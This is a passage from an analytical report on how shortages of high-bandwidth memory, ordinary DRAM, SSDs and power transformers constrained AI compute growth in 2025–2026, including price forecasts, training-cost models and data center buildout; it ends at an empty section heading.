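Another weakness is that Epoch AI measures supply by the HBM makers' revenue, which leaves out idle production lines. A high share shows that few other customers were buying, which doesn't necessarily mean there was a shortage. Better evidence of a shortage is that suppliers were sold out and that, as Epoch AI notes, customers reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix.

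### A supply ceiling for AI chips

If HBM is the binding constraint, its output limits how many chips designers can make:

maximum number of chips = HBM output ÷ HBM per chip

maximum H100e = number of chips × speed relative to an H100

The middle of Nomura's range for 2025 output is 2.9 billion gigabytes, enough for 36 million H100s at 80 GB each. The table repeats this calculation for each chip, as if the industry had made only that kind. The 192 GB for the TPU v7 is Google's specification.

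| Chip | HBM per chip | Speed (H100 = 1) | HBM per H100e | Maximum chips | Maximum H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 80 GB | 1 | 80 GB | 36 million | 36 million |
| H200 | 141 GB | 1 | 141 GB | 21 million | 21 million |
| B300 | 288 GB | about 2.5 | 115 GB | 10 million | 25 million |
| TPU v7 | 192 GB | about 2.3 | 83 GB | 15 million | 35 million |

The H200 has more memory than the H100 but the same computing speed, which lowers the maximum computing power that a given supply of HBM can support by more than 40%. The B300 is much faster than the H100, but its memory grew by even more than its speed, so it also provides less computing power per gigabyte of HBM. A forecaster who knew HBM output exactly but assumed the wrong chip could misestimate this maximum by a factor of 1.7.

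Designers sold about 13 million H100e in 2025, far below any of these ceilings. Inventory accounts for much of the gap. Nvidia held $21.4 billion of inventory in January 2026, valued at manufacturing cost, and Epoch AI attributes 70–80% of it to GPUs. If memory made up half of that portion, Nvidia was holding about $8 billion of HBM, almost a quarter of the year's output. Buyers other than the four designers took about another $3.5 billion. Subtracting both leaves two-thirds of the HBM, enough for 14 million H100e if it all went into H200s or 17 million if it all went into B300s. This overcorrects somewhat, because some of the chips sold in 2025 used memory bought in 2024, but it also omits the memory lost to packaging failures and the memory in the unsold H20s.

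The calculation is more useful for estimating growth than levels, because errors that recur every year cancel out. In September 2024, Nomura's forecast implied that HBM output would grow about 2.1-fold in 2025, and compute would have grown by the same factor if memory per H100e had not changed. This estimate was too low by a factor of 1.3, while the growth implied by Morgan Stanley's demand forecast was too low by a factor of 2. Most of the remaining error came from China. As Chinese purchases collapsed, the four designers' share of HBM rose from 66% to 90%. Accounting for that rise would have increased the forecast to about 2.8-fold, but few forecasters could have counted on it in September because the controls took effect only in December.

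The same method would have done badly in 2026. TrendForce expects HBM's share of all DRAM bits to rise only from 8% to 9% during the year, and memory makers can't come close to doubling total DRAM output over the same period. Yet the computing power of chips sold each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. Chip designers may have used up stocks of HBM, and Google is shipping more TPUs, which need less memory per H100e than Nvidia's chips. TrendForce's estimates of HBM's share may also be too low. In any case, HBM output did not strictly limit growth in computing power in 2026.

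Designers can also respond to a shortage by putting less memory in each chip. TrendForce's *DRAM Supply to Remain Tight in 2027* (2026) forecasts that HBM bit shipments will grow 50–60% in 2027 and reports that Nvidia is considering 8-layer stacks instead of 12-layer ones for its Rubin Ultra chip. If Nvidia keeps the same dies and the same number of stacks, memory per chip would fall by a third, and the same supply of HBM would be enough for 1.5 times as many chips. If a company made only this chip and received a constant share of HBM, its chip output would grow 125–140% instead of 50–60%.

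Analysts disagree about Nvidia's priorities. TrendForce thinks the company cares more about memory speed than about the number of chips. But the investment bank Cantor heard from industry contacts that Nvidia prefers 8-layer memory because it wants to keep shipments at about 15 million GPUs (박, 2026, *“HBM4 헐값이라더니”…美 IB가 본 SK하이닉스 가격은 달랐다*).

Cutting a chip's memory makes it less able to serve large models, and H100e doesn't measure this loss. To generate text, a chip has to read the model's parameters from memory repeatedly, so the amount and speed of memory often matter more than the speed of the processor. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026–2030* (Matsuoka, 2026) gives the example of a 750 GB model that fits on three GB300s but needs about ten H100s. A ceiling measured in H100e can therefore rise much more than the industry's capacity to serve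 large models.

### Price against quantity

HBM's price and quantity gave almost opposite signals. In mid-2025, buyers were negotiating lower prices for 2026, just before the four designers began to take nearly all the supply. A forecaster who watched only the price would have concluded that HBM was becoming plentiful.

The price remained uninformative for months after that. S&P Global (2026) reported in January that analysts expected HBM prices to rise that year by 1% at SK Hynix, 8% at Samsung and 22% at Micron. Ordinary DRAM prices were rising sharply by then, but annual contracts kept most of that increase out of HBM prices. According to TrendForce, a wafer of server DDR5 became more profitable than a wafer of HBM in the first quarter of 2026. TrendForce had predicted this the previous October, in *Tight DRAM Supply to Boost DDR5 Contract Prices* (2025).

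Some HBM is sold outside these contracts, on the spot market. IntuitionLabs, a consulting firm, reported that a 36 GB HBM3E part cost about $2,100 there in September 2026, compared with $300–400 under long-term agreements. The spot price is a poor guide to what Nvidia pays because so few parts are sold this way, but a spot price five to seven times the contract price is hard to explain without a serious shortage.

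Epoch AI's quantity estimates for 2025 came too late to help forecast that year. Forecasters had to rely on suppliers' statements that they were sold out and on banks' forecasts of output, which ranged from accurate to badly wrong on the demand side.

The contract price is more useful as an indicator of future supply. Memory makers can use their wafers for HBM or ordinary DRAM, and they have little reason to make more HBM while it earns less. TrendForce expects HBM's share of wafers to rise from 22% at the end of 2026 to 30% a year later, but says suppliers will adjust the split based on the prices they get. HBM takes more than two quarters to make, so a price agreed in the fall of 2026 can affect the number of AI chips from about the middle of 2027.

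### Forecasts of HBM prices in 2027

Forecasts of 2027 HBM prices rose during the negotiations. In July, Han (2026) reported in *HBM prices set to double in 2027* that industry sources thought prices could more than double. Most published forecasts in August were lower. TrendForce News' *NVIDIA’s Reported 15% Server Hike Boosts Samsung, SK hynix* (2026) cites analysts who expected a rise of more than 50% and UBS, which expected 79%. By early October, TrendForce was forecasting a 121% rise, according to 快科技.

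TrendForce's figure is the average price of all HBM, so it includes the effect of customers switching to HBM4, the more expensive generation that Nvidia's Rubin chips use. *HBM4 Prices Set to Double for AI Chip Makers by 2027* (Hart, 2026) cites a Korean newspaper report that a 36 GB HBM4 stack could rise from $600 to $1,300, or from about $2.10 to $4.50 per gigabit. If HBM4 goes from 20% of shipments in 2026 to 70% in 2027, the switch alone would raise the average by about 18% at 2026 prices, with HBM3E at $1.50 per gigabit. Most of the 121% increase would therefore have to come from higher prices for the same product.

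Estimates of the HBM4 price agree more closely than the growth rates do. Cantor's contacts said SK Hynix had agreed on different prices with different customers, and Samsung was asking for more than $4 per gigabit. EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026) reports a price range that TrendForce gave in November.

| HBM4 price in 2027 | Per gigabit | Per 36 GB stack |
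|---|---|---|
| Korean newspaper report, from Hart | about $4.50 | $1,300 |
| SK Hynix to Nvidia, from Cantor | $4.00 | $1,150 |
| SK Hynix to Broadcom, from Cantor | $4.50 | $1,300 |
| SK Hynix to AMD, from Cantor | $5.00 | $1,440 |
| TrendForce, November 2026 | $3.00–5.50 | $860–1,580 |

SK Hynix said on October 28 that it had settled 2027 HBM volumes and prices with its main customers, but it did not disclose the prices. It also said the profitability gap between HBM and ordinary DRAM would narrow significantly (박, 2026, *SK하이닉스 "내년 HBM 가격·물량 협의 완료…HBM4 가치 반영"*).

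These forecasts imply that spending on HBM will grow much faster than its supply. If shipments grow 50–60% and the average price rises 121%, spending will grow 3.3- to 3.5-fold (1.5 × 2.21 and 1.6 × 2.21). Spending was a reasonable proxy for the quantity of HBM in 2025, when prices were fairly stable, but in 2027 it would exaggerate the growth in quantity by a factor of more than two.

### Matsuoka's model of training costs

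Satoshi Matsuoka, a supercomputing researcher at Japan's RIKEN institute, used memory prices to forecast the cost of training. In his July 2026 model, the largest training runs cost about $1.5 billion in 2026, and each year they use 2.5 times as much compute as the year before. The cost of each operation falls 25% a year if HBM prices return to normal from 2028, but only 10% a year if the shortage lasts until 2030.

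The cost of a run therefore grows by a factor of 2.5 × 0.75 = 1.875 a year in the first case and 2.5 × 0.9 = 2.25 in the second. Over four years:

$1.5 billion × 1.875⁴ ≈ $18.5 billion

$1.5 billion × 2.25⁴ ≈ $38.4 billion

These results match the $18 billion and $38 billion that Matsuoka reports for 2030. The shortage roughly doubles the cost of a run, but a small change in the growth assumption has just as large an effect:

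| Annual growth in training compute | Cost in 2030 if HBM prices normalize | Cost in 2030 if the shortage lasts |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5× (Matsuoka) | $18 billion | $38 billion |
| 3× | $38 billion | $80 billion |
| 4× | $120 billion | $250 billion |
| 5× | $300 billion | $620 billion |

The 2.5-fold growth is Matsuoka's assumption, and it is well below the fivefold annual growth of frontier language models since 2020. Current budgets also point to faster growth. OpenAI's spending on compute is tripling each year, and if the cost of an operation falls 25%, three times the money buys four times the compute.

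But the lower rows of the table show why growth may slow. At fivefold growth, a single run in 2030 would cost at least $300 billion. The world's new computing capacity is growing about 2.5-fold a year, so a developer could sustain roughly Matsuoka's rate by using a constant share of each year's new chips for its largest run. That makes 2.5 a sensible long-term guess, though it is probably too low for the next year or two.

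The model also takes the growth of compute as given, so higher memory prices can raise the cost of a run but not reduce its size. For forecasting compute, it is more useful to hold the budget fixed and estimate how HBM prices change the size of the run. If the shortage lasts, a developer with $18.5 billion for its largest run in 2030 could buy less than half as much compute as it could without the shortage, and training compute would grow about 2.1-fold a year instead of 2.5-fold.

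The size of the effect depends on how much of the increase chip designers pass on. Matsuoka assumes that a Rubin accelerator will cost $58,000 in 2028 if memory prices normalize and $78,000 if they don't, a difference of $20,000. A chip with 288 GB of HBM4 has eight 36 GB stacks. If each stack costs $700 more, as in the newspaper report that Hart cites, the chip costs $5,600 more to make. Nvidia would have to add its usual margin to that extra cost for the difference to be as large as Matsuoka assumes. At a gross margin of 75%, the selling price is four times the cost, so an extra $5,600 of memory cost adds about $22,000 to the price.

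Nvidia reportedly plans to raise server prices by more than 15% in early 2027, which would add over $8,000 to the $55,000 that Matsuoka assumes for a GB300. That would more than cover a $5,600 increase in memory costs but fall well short of the full markup. If Nvidia continues to price this way, a long HBM shortage would raise the cost of training by less than Matsuoka's model predicts.

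## Ordinary memory and storage, 2025–2026

Annual contracts kept HBM prices fairly stable into 2026. Prices for ordinary DRAM and NAND flash responded much sooner because buyers renegotiate many contracts for them every quarter. By the end of 2026, ordinary DRAM cost about six times as much as in the third quarter of 2025, even though AI chips use HBM instead.

### Prices by quarter

The table shows the rise in contract prices from one quarter to the next. Enterprise SSDs are the solid-state drives that data centers use. All figures come from TrendForce, directly or through the trade press, and (f) marks a forecast.

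| Quarter | Ordinary DRAM | NAND flash | Enterprise SSDs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | about 11% (inferred) | 5–10% (f) | up to 8% (inferred) |
| Q4 2025 | 45–50% | 20–25% (f) | over 25% (f) |
| Q1 2026 | 93–98% | about 60% | about 80% |
| Q2 2026 | 58–63% (f) | 70–75% (f) | no figure |
| Q3 2026 | 13–18% | 13–18% | 20–25% |
| Q4 2026 | 10–15% (f) | 15–20% (f) | faster than in Q3 (f) |

The inferred figures are based on TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026), which gives price rises of 64% for server DRAM and about 35% for enterprise SSDs over the second half of 2025. Dividing the half-year growth factor by the fourth quarter's gives the third quarter's (for DRAM, 1.64 ÷ 1.475 ≈ 1.11). The NAND forecasts for 2025 come from I-Connect007's *Inference AI Driving Structural Shifts in High-Capacity Storage, Nearline SSD Demand Surges* and DQIndia's *AI infrastructure continues to strengthen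 NAND Flash demand*. The latest DRAM and NAND figures come from Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026), which prints the third-quarter range for NAND as "18~13%", presumably by mistake.

Multiplying the midpoints for DRAM from the fourth quarter of 2025 onwards gives the sixfold increase:

1.475 × 1.955 × 1.605 × 1.155 × 1.125 ≈ 6.0

Prices of single chips rose similarly. According to TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*, the contract price of a 16-gigabit DDR5 chip rose from $8.70 in October 2025 to $48 in September 2026. The 8-gigabit DDR4 chip that had peaked at $8.19 in 2018 reached $27.50 in October 2026.

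The price data for enterprise SSDs are less consistent. In August, TrendForce expected prices to rise 235% over 2026. Its figures for the first, third and fourth quarters together imply at least a 2.7-fold increase, which leaves a rise of at most 24% for the second quarter. But TrendForce's *Higher Prices and Shipments Drive Top Five Enterprise SSD Vendors’ Revenue* (2026) reports that the five largest vendors' revenue doubled in that quarter, so the annual figure is probably too low.

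TrendForce's *AI Server Storage Demand Surges* (2026) reports severe hard disk shortages and longer lead times in the last quarter of 2025, which pushed some buyers towards SSDs. TrendForce does not give quarterly disk prices, but they must have risen more slowly than SSD prices, because its *Enterprise SSD Contract Price 3Q26* describes a widening price gap between the two.

The clearest sign of long lead times for DRAM is that cloud companies were already discussing 2027 supplies in October 2025, according to TrendForce's *Server DIMM Price Oct. 2025* (2025). New factories take longer. The consulting firm Deloitte expects the capacity that makers are now paying for to arrive in 2029 or 2030, although TrendForce expects some new factories to raise output in the second half of 2027.

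### How the shortage spread

HBM and ordinary DRAM compete for the same production lines, but the increase in HBM production was too small to explain a sixfold price rise by itself. TrendForce estimates that HBM's share of DRAM wafers rises from 18% to 22% during 2026. If total wafer output stays the same, other DRAM gets about 5% fewer wafers (78 ÷ 82 ≈ 0.95). If buyers cut their purchases by only 1% for every 10% rise in price, a 5% shortfall raises the price by about 60%. A sixfold rise would require a shortfall of about 17%.

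Servers took much of the remaining DRAM. TrendForce estimates that HBM and RDIMMs, the standard memory modules for servers, will make up 51% of all DRAM bits in 2026. Cloud companies accepted higher prices, and makers of PCs and phones had to follow to keep their allocations. Memory makers also used "catch-up pricing", raising the prices of products that had lagged behind, according to TrendForce's *AI Server Demand to Drive Memory Contract Price Increases in 2Q26* (2026). Even old types of DRAM became scarce as the three largest makers moved on to newer ones. Revenue at Nanya, a smaller Taiwanese company that still makes the old types, rose 60% in the third quarter of 2026, according to Evertiq's *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering* (2026).

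The shortage spread to storage in several ways. TrendForce's *Memory Price Outlook for 1Q26 Sharply Upgraded* (2026) reports that memory makers converted some NAND production lines to DRAM because they expected DRAM to be more profitable. Some SSDs contain DRAM, and TrendForce's *AI Server Demand Continues to Support Memory Prices in 3Q26* (2026) explains that a lack of DRAM limited production of small, fast drives. Expensive DRAM also encouraged data center operators to keep more working data on SSDs.

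### Forecasts of the rise

DRAM prices roughly tripled in the first half of 2026, although on September 10, 2025, TrendForce still expected them to fall (*DRAM Market Bulletin*, 2025). The table compares TrendForce's quarterly forecasts with its later figures. The last column shows the ratio of the price level implied by the later figure to the level implied by the first forecast.

| Quarter and product | First forecast | Revised forecasts | Later figure | Error factor |
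|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2025, DRAM | 8–13% | 18–23%, then 45–50% | 45–50% | 1.33 |
| Q1 2026, DRAM | 55–60% | 90–95% | 93–98% | 1.24 |
| Q1 2026, NAND | 33–38% | 55–60% | about 60% | 1.18 |
| Q3 2026, DRAM | 13–18% | | 13–18% | 1.00 |
| Q3 2026, NAND | 10–15% | | 13–18% | 1.03 |

For late 2025, the first forecast comes from DRAMeXchange, TrendForce's price-tracking site, and the final figure from I-Connect007's *Price Rally Drives 4Q25 DRAM Revenue Up 29.4%*. For the first quarter of 2026, the first forecasts come from TrendForce's *Memory Makers Prioritize Server Applications, Driving Across-the-Board Price Increases in 1Q26* (2026). The later figures come from TrendForce's *Rapid Contract Price Surge Drives 1Q26 DRAM Industry Up 81% QoQ* (2026) and, for NAND, Tom's Hardware's *DRAM prices predicted to jump 63% in Q2, NAND up to 75%*.

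TrendForce's *DRAM Industry Revenue Rises 59.5% QoQ in 2Q26* gives revenue for the second quarter of 2026 but not prices. Shipments grew only modestly, so most of the revenue growth must have come from higher prices, and the forecast price increase of 58–63% was probably close.

TrendForce's accurate revisions came late. It revised its forecast for the fourth quarter of 2025 to 45–50% on November 26, more than halfway through the quarter. Its raised forecast of February 2026, 53–58% for enterprise SSDs, was still well below the rise of about 80% that its *AI Agent Boom Triggers Enterprise SSD Supply Crunch* (2026) later reported.

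TrendForce did much better at forecasting the slowdown. Assuming that DRAM prices would rise as fast as in the previous quarter would have produced forecasts that were off by a factor of 1.33 in both the fourth quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, and by 1.39 in the third quarter of 2026. TrendForce missed the start of the boom just as badly as this crude method, but in July 2026 it correctly expected much smaller increases. *Memory prices defy cooling hopes as AI demand drives fresh 3Q26 hikes* (Li, 2026) reported that memory makers were then signalling rises of around 30%. TrendForce's figure may be slightly low, since Barclays data quoted by TechRadar showed that prices rose 20% for DDR5 and 24% for DDR4 over three months.

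Other specialists also greatly underestimated the price rise. In January 2026, analysts expected Samsung's average price for ordinary DRAM to rise 116% over the year, SK Hynix's 78% and Micron's 54% (Jishnu and Ansari, 2026, *AI memory boom squeezes legacy DRAM supply, pushing prices higher*). Contract prices nearly doubled in the first quarter alone.

TechInsights' *Component Price Landscape Q1 2026* (2026) raised the research firm's forecast of memory revenue growth in 2026 from 66% to 207% in a single quarter. Even the higher figure was probably too low. Deloitte puts memory sales in 2025 at $230 billion, so growth of 207% would bring them to about $706 billion. By TrendForce's count, DRAM makers earned $444 billion in the first three quarters of 2026, and the five largest NAND makers earned $108 billion in the first two. If quarterly sales merely stay at the last of these levels, the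 total for the year will be about $880 billion, or 3.8 times the 2025 figure. (The firms may define the market differently, but the difference is unlikely to be large enough to rescue the forecast.)

### OpenAI's agreements with Samsung and SK Hynix

Early in the price rise, on October 1, 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced partnerships with Samsung and SK Hynix for Stargate, its data center program. The memory makers would expand production, "targeting 900,000 DRAM wafer starts per month". OpenAI gave no price, purchase quantity or delivery date.

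The documents were letters of intent. The Korea Daily's *Samsung, SK hynix to supply chips for OpenAI’s $500 billion Stargate project* says that OpenAI signed one with four Samsung affiliates, and that the 900,000 wafers were OpenAI's forecast of Stargate's needs. According to The Deep Dive's *OpenAI Locked Up 40% of Global RAM With No Obligation to Buy*, neither letter required anyone to buy or deliver a chip. Contrary Research's *Is the Memory Shortage Intentional* describes the letters as deals to buy uncut wafers, which goes further than OpenAI's announcement. It also reports that a South Korean presidential adviser tied the volume to 2029.

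Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's Stargate project to consume up to 40% of global DRAM output* compares the project's projected demand with a world capacity of about 2.07 million DRAM wafers a month. That demand was more than twice what the whole industry was then using for HBM.

DRAM prices were already rising before the announcement, by perhaps 11% in the third quarter, and TrendForce expected a similar rise in the fourth. By the end of October it had raised that forecast to 18–23%, and the final figure was 45–50%. The letters could have contributed if other buyers hurried to secure supplies before OpenAI did.

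Other explanations fit the timing too. TrendForce attributed its October revision to cloud companies' growing orders, without mentioning OpenAI. PC shipments in the fourth quarter also exceeded expectations, which left even large PC makers short of memory. Enterprise SSD prices rose sharply at about the same time, although OpenAI's announced target covered only DRAM. The letters may have accelerated the price rise, but there is little reason to think they were its main cause.

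A year later, Samsung was reportedly supplying HBM4 for Jalapeño, OpenAI's first custom chip, according to TrendForce News' *OpenAI Says It Is Working with Samsung on Next-Gen Chips* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met about 50 Samsung executives in November 2026, but TechRadar's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman chats up Samsung* found no announcement of a new memory deal.

A forecaster should therefore have treated the 900,000 wafers as evidence of OpenAI's ambitions for the end of the decade. Counting them as purchases would have greatly overstated demand in 2026, and assuming that no one else could buy that memory would have understated the supply left for other AI developers.

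### AI demand, past caution and stockpiling

The evidence for strong AI demand is good. PC and phone shipments fell about 20%, according to TechRadar, but memory makers still sold everything they could make. TrendForce expects demand for enterprise SSDs, measured in bits, to grow more than 80% in 2026.

Volumes grew much less than revenue. Counterpoint, quoted by TechRadar, found that DRAM revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 369% higher than a year earlier, while bit shipments rose only about 4% in the quarter. Enterprise SSDs followed the same pattern at first. Their revenue rose 86% in the first quarter of 2026 and their price rose about 80%, so vendors shipped only about 3% more (1.86 ÷ 1.80 ≈ 1.03).

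Supply responded slowly, partly because makers had been cautious. According to TrendForce, NAND makers cut production early in 2025 to reduce a surplus and, after many past crashes, were reluctant to expand late in the year. DRAM makers began 2026 with little free factory space and relied mainly on process upgrades to increase output. Makers have since become less cautious, and Deloitte expects the three largest memory makers to more than quadruple their combined capital spending between 2024 and 2027.

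Stockpiling added to the demand. In late 2025 cloud companies built up inventories of SSDs because a shortage could delay far more expensive AI servers. PC makers stocked up in the first half of 2026, and TrendForce's *NAND Flash Market Bulletin* (2026) reported in June that inventories at memory module makers were growing rapidly. In the third quarter, a shortage of ordinary processors (CPUs) delayed server shipments, and buyers accumulated SSDs while they waited, so some of the storage sold that quarter was not yet in working computers.

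The evidence that buyers placed duplicate orders is weaker. The closest is TrendForce's comment in February 2026 that suppliers had to allocate memory by assessing customers' actual demand, which suggests that they didn't assume every order reflected real need.

Stockpiling probably affected the prices of consumer products more than those of servers. Module makers became more cautious, and in October 2026 the price of a benchmark NAND chip stopped rising after 21 months of increases. At about the same time, TrendForce expected enterprise SSD prices to rise faster. If stockpiling had also been the main support for server prices, they should have weakened too.

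### Long-term agreements

By October 2026, memory makers had committed up to 70% of their capacity to long-term agreements, according to Han (2026). AI and cloud companies were signing agreements for three to five years. TrendForce estimates that price ceilings cover nearly half of purchases, which is compatible with Han's figure because only some of the agreements include a ceiling.

When some purchases have reached their price ceilings, the average price rise can understate a continuing shortage. If half of all purchases had reached their ceilings, TrendForce's forecast of a 10–15% average rise in the fourth quarter of 2026 would require a 20–30% rise in the other half. A forecaster who saw only the average might conclude that supply had nearly caught up with demand.

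The agreements also make the remaining market more volatile. If 70% of capacity is committed and those buyers take their full volumes, a 5% fall in total demand comes entirely from the other 30%, cutting demand in that part of the market by about 17%. Prices there could fall sharply even if AI companies' purchases hardly changed.

The buyers outside the agreements are also less typical of AI demand. Many are module makers and smaller electronics companies, which respond quickly to weak consumer sales. In July 2026, TrendForce's *DRAM Market Bulletin* (2026) reported few transactions on the spot market but forecast a surge in server contract prices. Spot prices alone would not have shown how strong server demand was.

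Cloud companies still influence prices at the margin. North American cloud companies ordered additional RDIMMs after signing their agreements, and Evertiq reports that these orders were the main reason DRAM contract prices rose in the third quarter of 2026.

The agreements could be a useful indicator of future supply. According to TrendForce's *DRAM Market Bulletin* of July 1, 2026, makers are using the predictable income to pay for new equipment and factories. A multi-year commitment gives them a stronger reason to build than one quarter of high prices does, but outsiders rarely see its volume or terms.

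### Memory prices, storage and AI compute

Ordinary DRAM prices have had little relation to growth in AI compute. In the year to the third quarter of 2025, when DRAM was only beginning to get expensive, Nvidia's sales of computing power grew 2.9-fold. Over the following year DRAM prices rose more than fivefold, but the computing power of new AI chips kept growing roughly 2.5-fold a year. A forecaster would have been wrong to take the price rise as a sign that compute growth was accelerating, or to expect the shortage to stop it.

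Much of the new demand for DRAM came from servers without AI chips. AI agents run programs, search files and use websites, and much of that work happens on CPUs. TrendForce says cloud companies have shifted their priorities from specialized AI servers to general-purpose ones as they turn from training to inference (running finished models for users). Estimates of computing power in H100-equivalents leave out these general-purpose servers. In the third quarter of 2026, HBM's share of DRAM revenue fell even though HBM revenue nearly doubled, because sales of other DRAM grew faster.

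TrendForce expects that cloud companies might also install less memory in each system, much as Nvidia may do with HBM, and still deploy the number of AI chips they planned.

Storage demand is tied more closely to running AI models than to training them. TrendForce's *Global Top Five Enterprise SSD Vendors Post Over 50% QoQ Revenue Growth* (2026) attributes much of the demand in late 2025 to inference. Models that serve many users have to retrieve documents and keep track of long conversations and tasks. SSDs are slower than DRAM but much cheaper per gigabyte, so operators can use them for working data that isn't needed instantly.

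Training text takes up little space. At about four bytes per token, 400 trillion tokens would occupy 1,600 terabytes, which would fit on seven of the 245-terabyte drives that Kioxia was testing with customers in 2026. Images, video and saved copies of partly trained models need much more room, and TrendForce lists training datasets among the uses of high-capacity SSDs. But a developer can train a larger model on the same data without buying much more storage, while users' files and agents' work take up more space as use grows.

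TrendForce infers these uses from what buyers and suppliers report, since sales figures don't show what a drive will store. If its explanation is right, rising SSD demand is evidence that AI companies expect their models to be used more. SSD demand could also rise while training runs grow more slowly, if serving users takes chips away from training.

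## Power transformers and data center construction

Memory gets scarce and expensive within a few months, but the electrical equipment for a data center can take years to arrive. NIAC's *Addressing the Critical Shortage of Power Transformers* (2024), a draft report by executives who advise the US president on infrastructure, put the wait for a new transformer at two to four years, up from months in 2020. If that wait had limited AI developers, compute growth should have slowed by 2026.

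### What power transformers do

A transformer changes the voltage of an electric current. At ten times the voltage, a line needs a tenth of the current to carry the same power. The heat lost in the wire is proportional to the square of the current, so it falls to a hundredth. Grids therefore send power over long distances at high voltage. Power plants need generator step-up transformers to raise the voltage for transmission. A large AI data center usually has a substation nearby, where power transformers lower the voltage, and smaller transformers inside the site lower it further.

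NIAC classes transformers that operate above 34,500 volts as large power transformers and the rest as distribution transformers. Distribution transformers, the kind on utility poles, make up nearly 98% of US demand by number of units, according to *Transformer troubles* by Wood Mackenzie, a consulting firm whose surveys are the usual source for transformer waiting times. Figures that cover all transformers can therefore be misleading about the large ones that data centers wait for.

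Supply grows slowly for several reasons. Transformer cores need a special electrical steel, and the United States makes little of it. Manufacturers have trouble finding and training skilled workers, often because their factories are in rural areas. Designs also vary so much that mass production is difficult. Utility Dive, a trade publication, cites a count of over 80,000 transformer types in the US power system. Manufacturers had also been through booms and busts, including the housing bubble of the 2000s, so they hesitated to build new factories even when demand was clearly rising. Industrial News' *Can the US catch up to transformer demand?* puts imports at an estimated 80% of the US supply of power transformers in 2025.

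### Waiting times and prices

The table's 2010 figures come from an Energy Department study quoted in Reliamag's *The Aging Transformer Fleet*. The 2025 figures come from Wood Mackenzie's survey, as reported by the law firm Foley & Lardner. The 2026 figures come from Rystad Energy's *Grid Equipment Market Outlook*, which may cover a different mix of buyers and countries.

| Date | Wait for power transformers | Source |
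|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 5–12 months from US factories, 6–16 from foreign ones | Reliamag |
| 2021 | about 50 weeks | NIAC |
| 2024 | 120 weeks on average, 80–210 for large units | NIAC |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 128 weeks (144 for generator step-up units) | Foley & Lardner |
| 2026 | over 12 months for most units, over 24 for the largest | Rystad Energy |

Most of the increase in waiting times had happened by 2024, and most of the increase in prices came earlier. The official US price index for transformers rose 18% in seven months, from 350 in February 2022 to 412 that September, according to YCharts' *US Producer Price Index*, which republishes the series. It rose only 9% in the next 44 months, reaching 449.9 in May 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Producer Price Index by Industry*. More than 60% of the increase since February 2022 came before OpenAI released ChatGPT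 in November 2022.

The index covers many kinds of transformer, so prices for the largest units could have risen more than it shows. Wood Mackenzie's survey found that power transformers cost 77% more in mid-2025 than in 2019. This does not indicate a new surge, because NIAC had already reported an 80% increase for transformers in general a year earlier.

Steel and copper costs explain only part of the increase in transformer prices. Wood Mackenzie's *4 years into a difficult transformers market in the US* found that manufacturers' margins on power transformers had grown fourfold because demand exceeded what they could make. Manufacturers still let the order queue grow much more than the price. A forecaster who followed only the price index would have thought the shortage was nearly over by 2023.

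A wider Bureau of Labor Statistics index for electrical equipment rose 4.4% between June and October 2026. That is fast for this market, but metal prices or tariffs could have caused it as easily as demand from data centers.

### How much of the demand comes from AI

The shortage began before AI data centers were a major concern. A representative of the manufacturers' association NEMA told Utility Dive in 2024 that nobody was talking about data centers or large-scale AI when discussion of a shortage started. The figures of 50 and 120 weeks, which NIAC and many others repeated, come from *Supply shortages and an inflexible market*, in which Chopra, a solar analyst, warned about delays to renewable energy projects.

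Renewables need far more transformer capacity than conventional plants for the same amount of energy. In an example from NIAC, a 1,000 MW thermal plant that runs at 90% of its capacity on average produces as much energy as a 5,000 MW solar farm that averages 18%. The solar farm's transformers must handle its full output at midday. This helps explain why US demand for generator step-up units rose 274% between 2019 and 2025, compared with 116% for power transformers.

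Replacing old transformers is another large source of demand. The average large power transformer in the United States was 38 years old in 2020, near or past the end of its design life. Electric cars and heat pumps add to the load on local grids, and utilities need spares to recover from storms. Many postponed projects also resumed at once when the economy reopened after the pandemic.

Wood Mackenzie breaks down demand by type of transformer rather than by buyer, so its figures don't give data centers' share of orders, but a rough calculation suggests how large it might be. SynMax, which tracks construction by satellite, reports in *Data Center Construction Trends* (2026) that US data centers added about 11 GW of capacity in 2025. If each gigawatt needs 3 gigavolt-amperes (GVA) of large transformers, counting spares and the units at power plants, data centers would have needed about 33 GVA.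 One GVA of transformer capacity can carry roughly one gigawatt. By comparison, Rystad Energy expected factories with nearly 200 GVA of additional capacity to open in 2026 alone, though across many countries.

If these figures are roughly right, AI companies could get the transformers they need by outbidding other buyers, much as chip designers could once outbid phone makers for processor wafers. They can afford to. Epoch AI's *Methodology* puts the cost of a gigawatt of computing at $38 billion, of which $26 billion is for servers and networks. If this hardware lasts five years, leaving it idle wastes over $400 million a month. A solar developer has much less reason to pay extra for early delivery.

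### What developers built during the shortage

According to Epoch AI, the record for computing capacity at one site has grown 3.3-fold a year since August 2024, doubling every seven months. The estimate is based on only ten record-holders. When Epoch AI randomly varied their dates and sizes to reflect measurement error, the growth rate was mostly between 2.3-fold and 5.1-fold a year.

The largest AI data center had a capacity of about 100,000 H100 equivalents (H100e) in September 2024. By the end of November 2026, the largest was Colossus 2 in Memphis, with 1,475,000 H100e, according to Epoch AI. Capacity at the largest site grew almost 15-fold in 27 months, about as long as the average wait for a transformer in 2024.

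Electrical equipment has to keep up with power rather than computing capacity, and power has grown more slowly. Epoch AI estimates that the power record has doubled every ten months, or grown 2.3-fold a year. Compared with 3.3-fold annual growth in computing capacity, this implies that the largest sites got about 1.4 times as much computing from each watt every year (3.3 ÷ 2.3).

Colossus 2 grew much faster than the usual wait for power transformers would allow. Its owner, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), started construction in about February 2025 and was running the equivalent of 280,000 H100s by October. At the average wait of 128 weeks, power transformers ordered at the start of construction would have arrived in August 2027.

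### Ways around the queue

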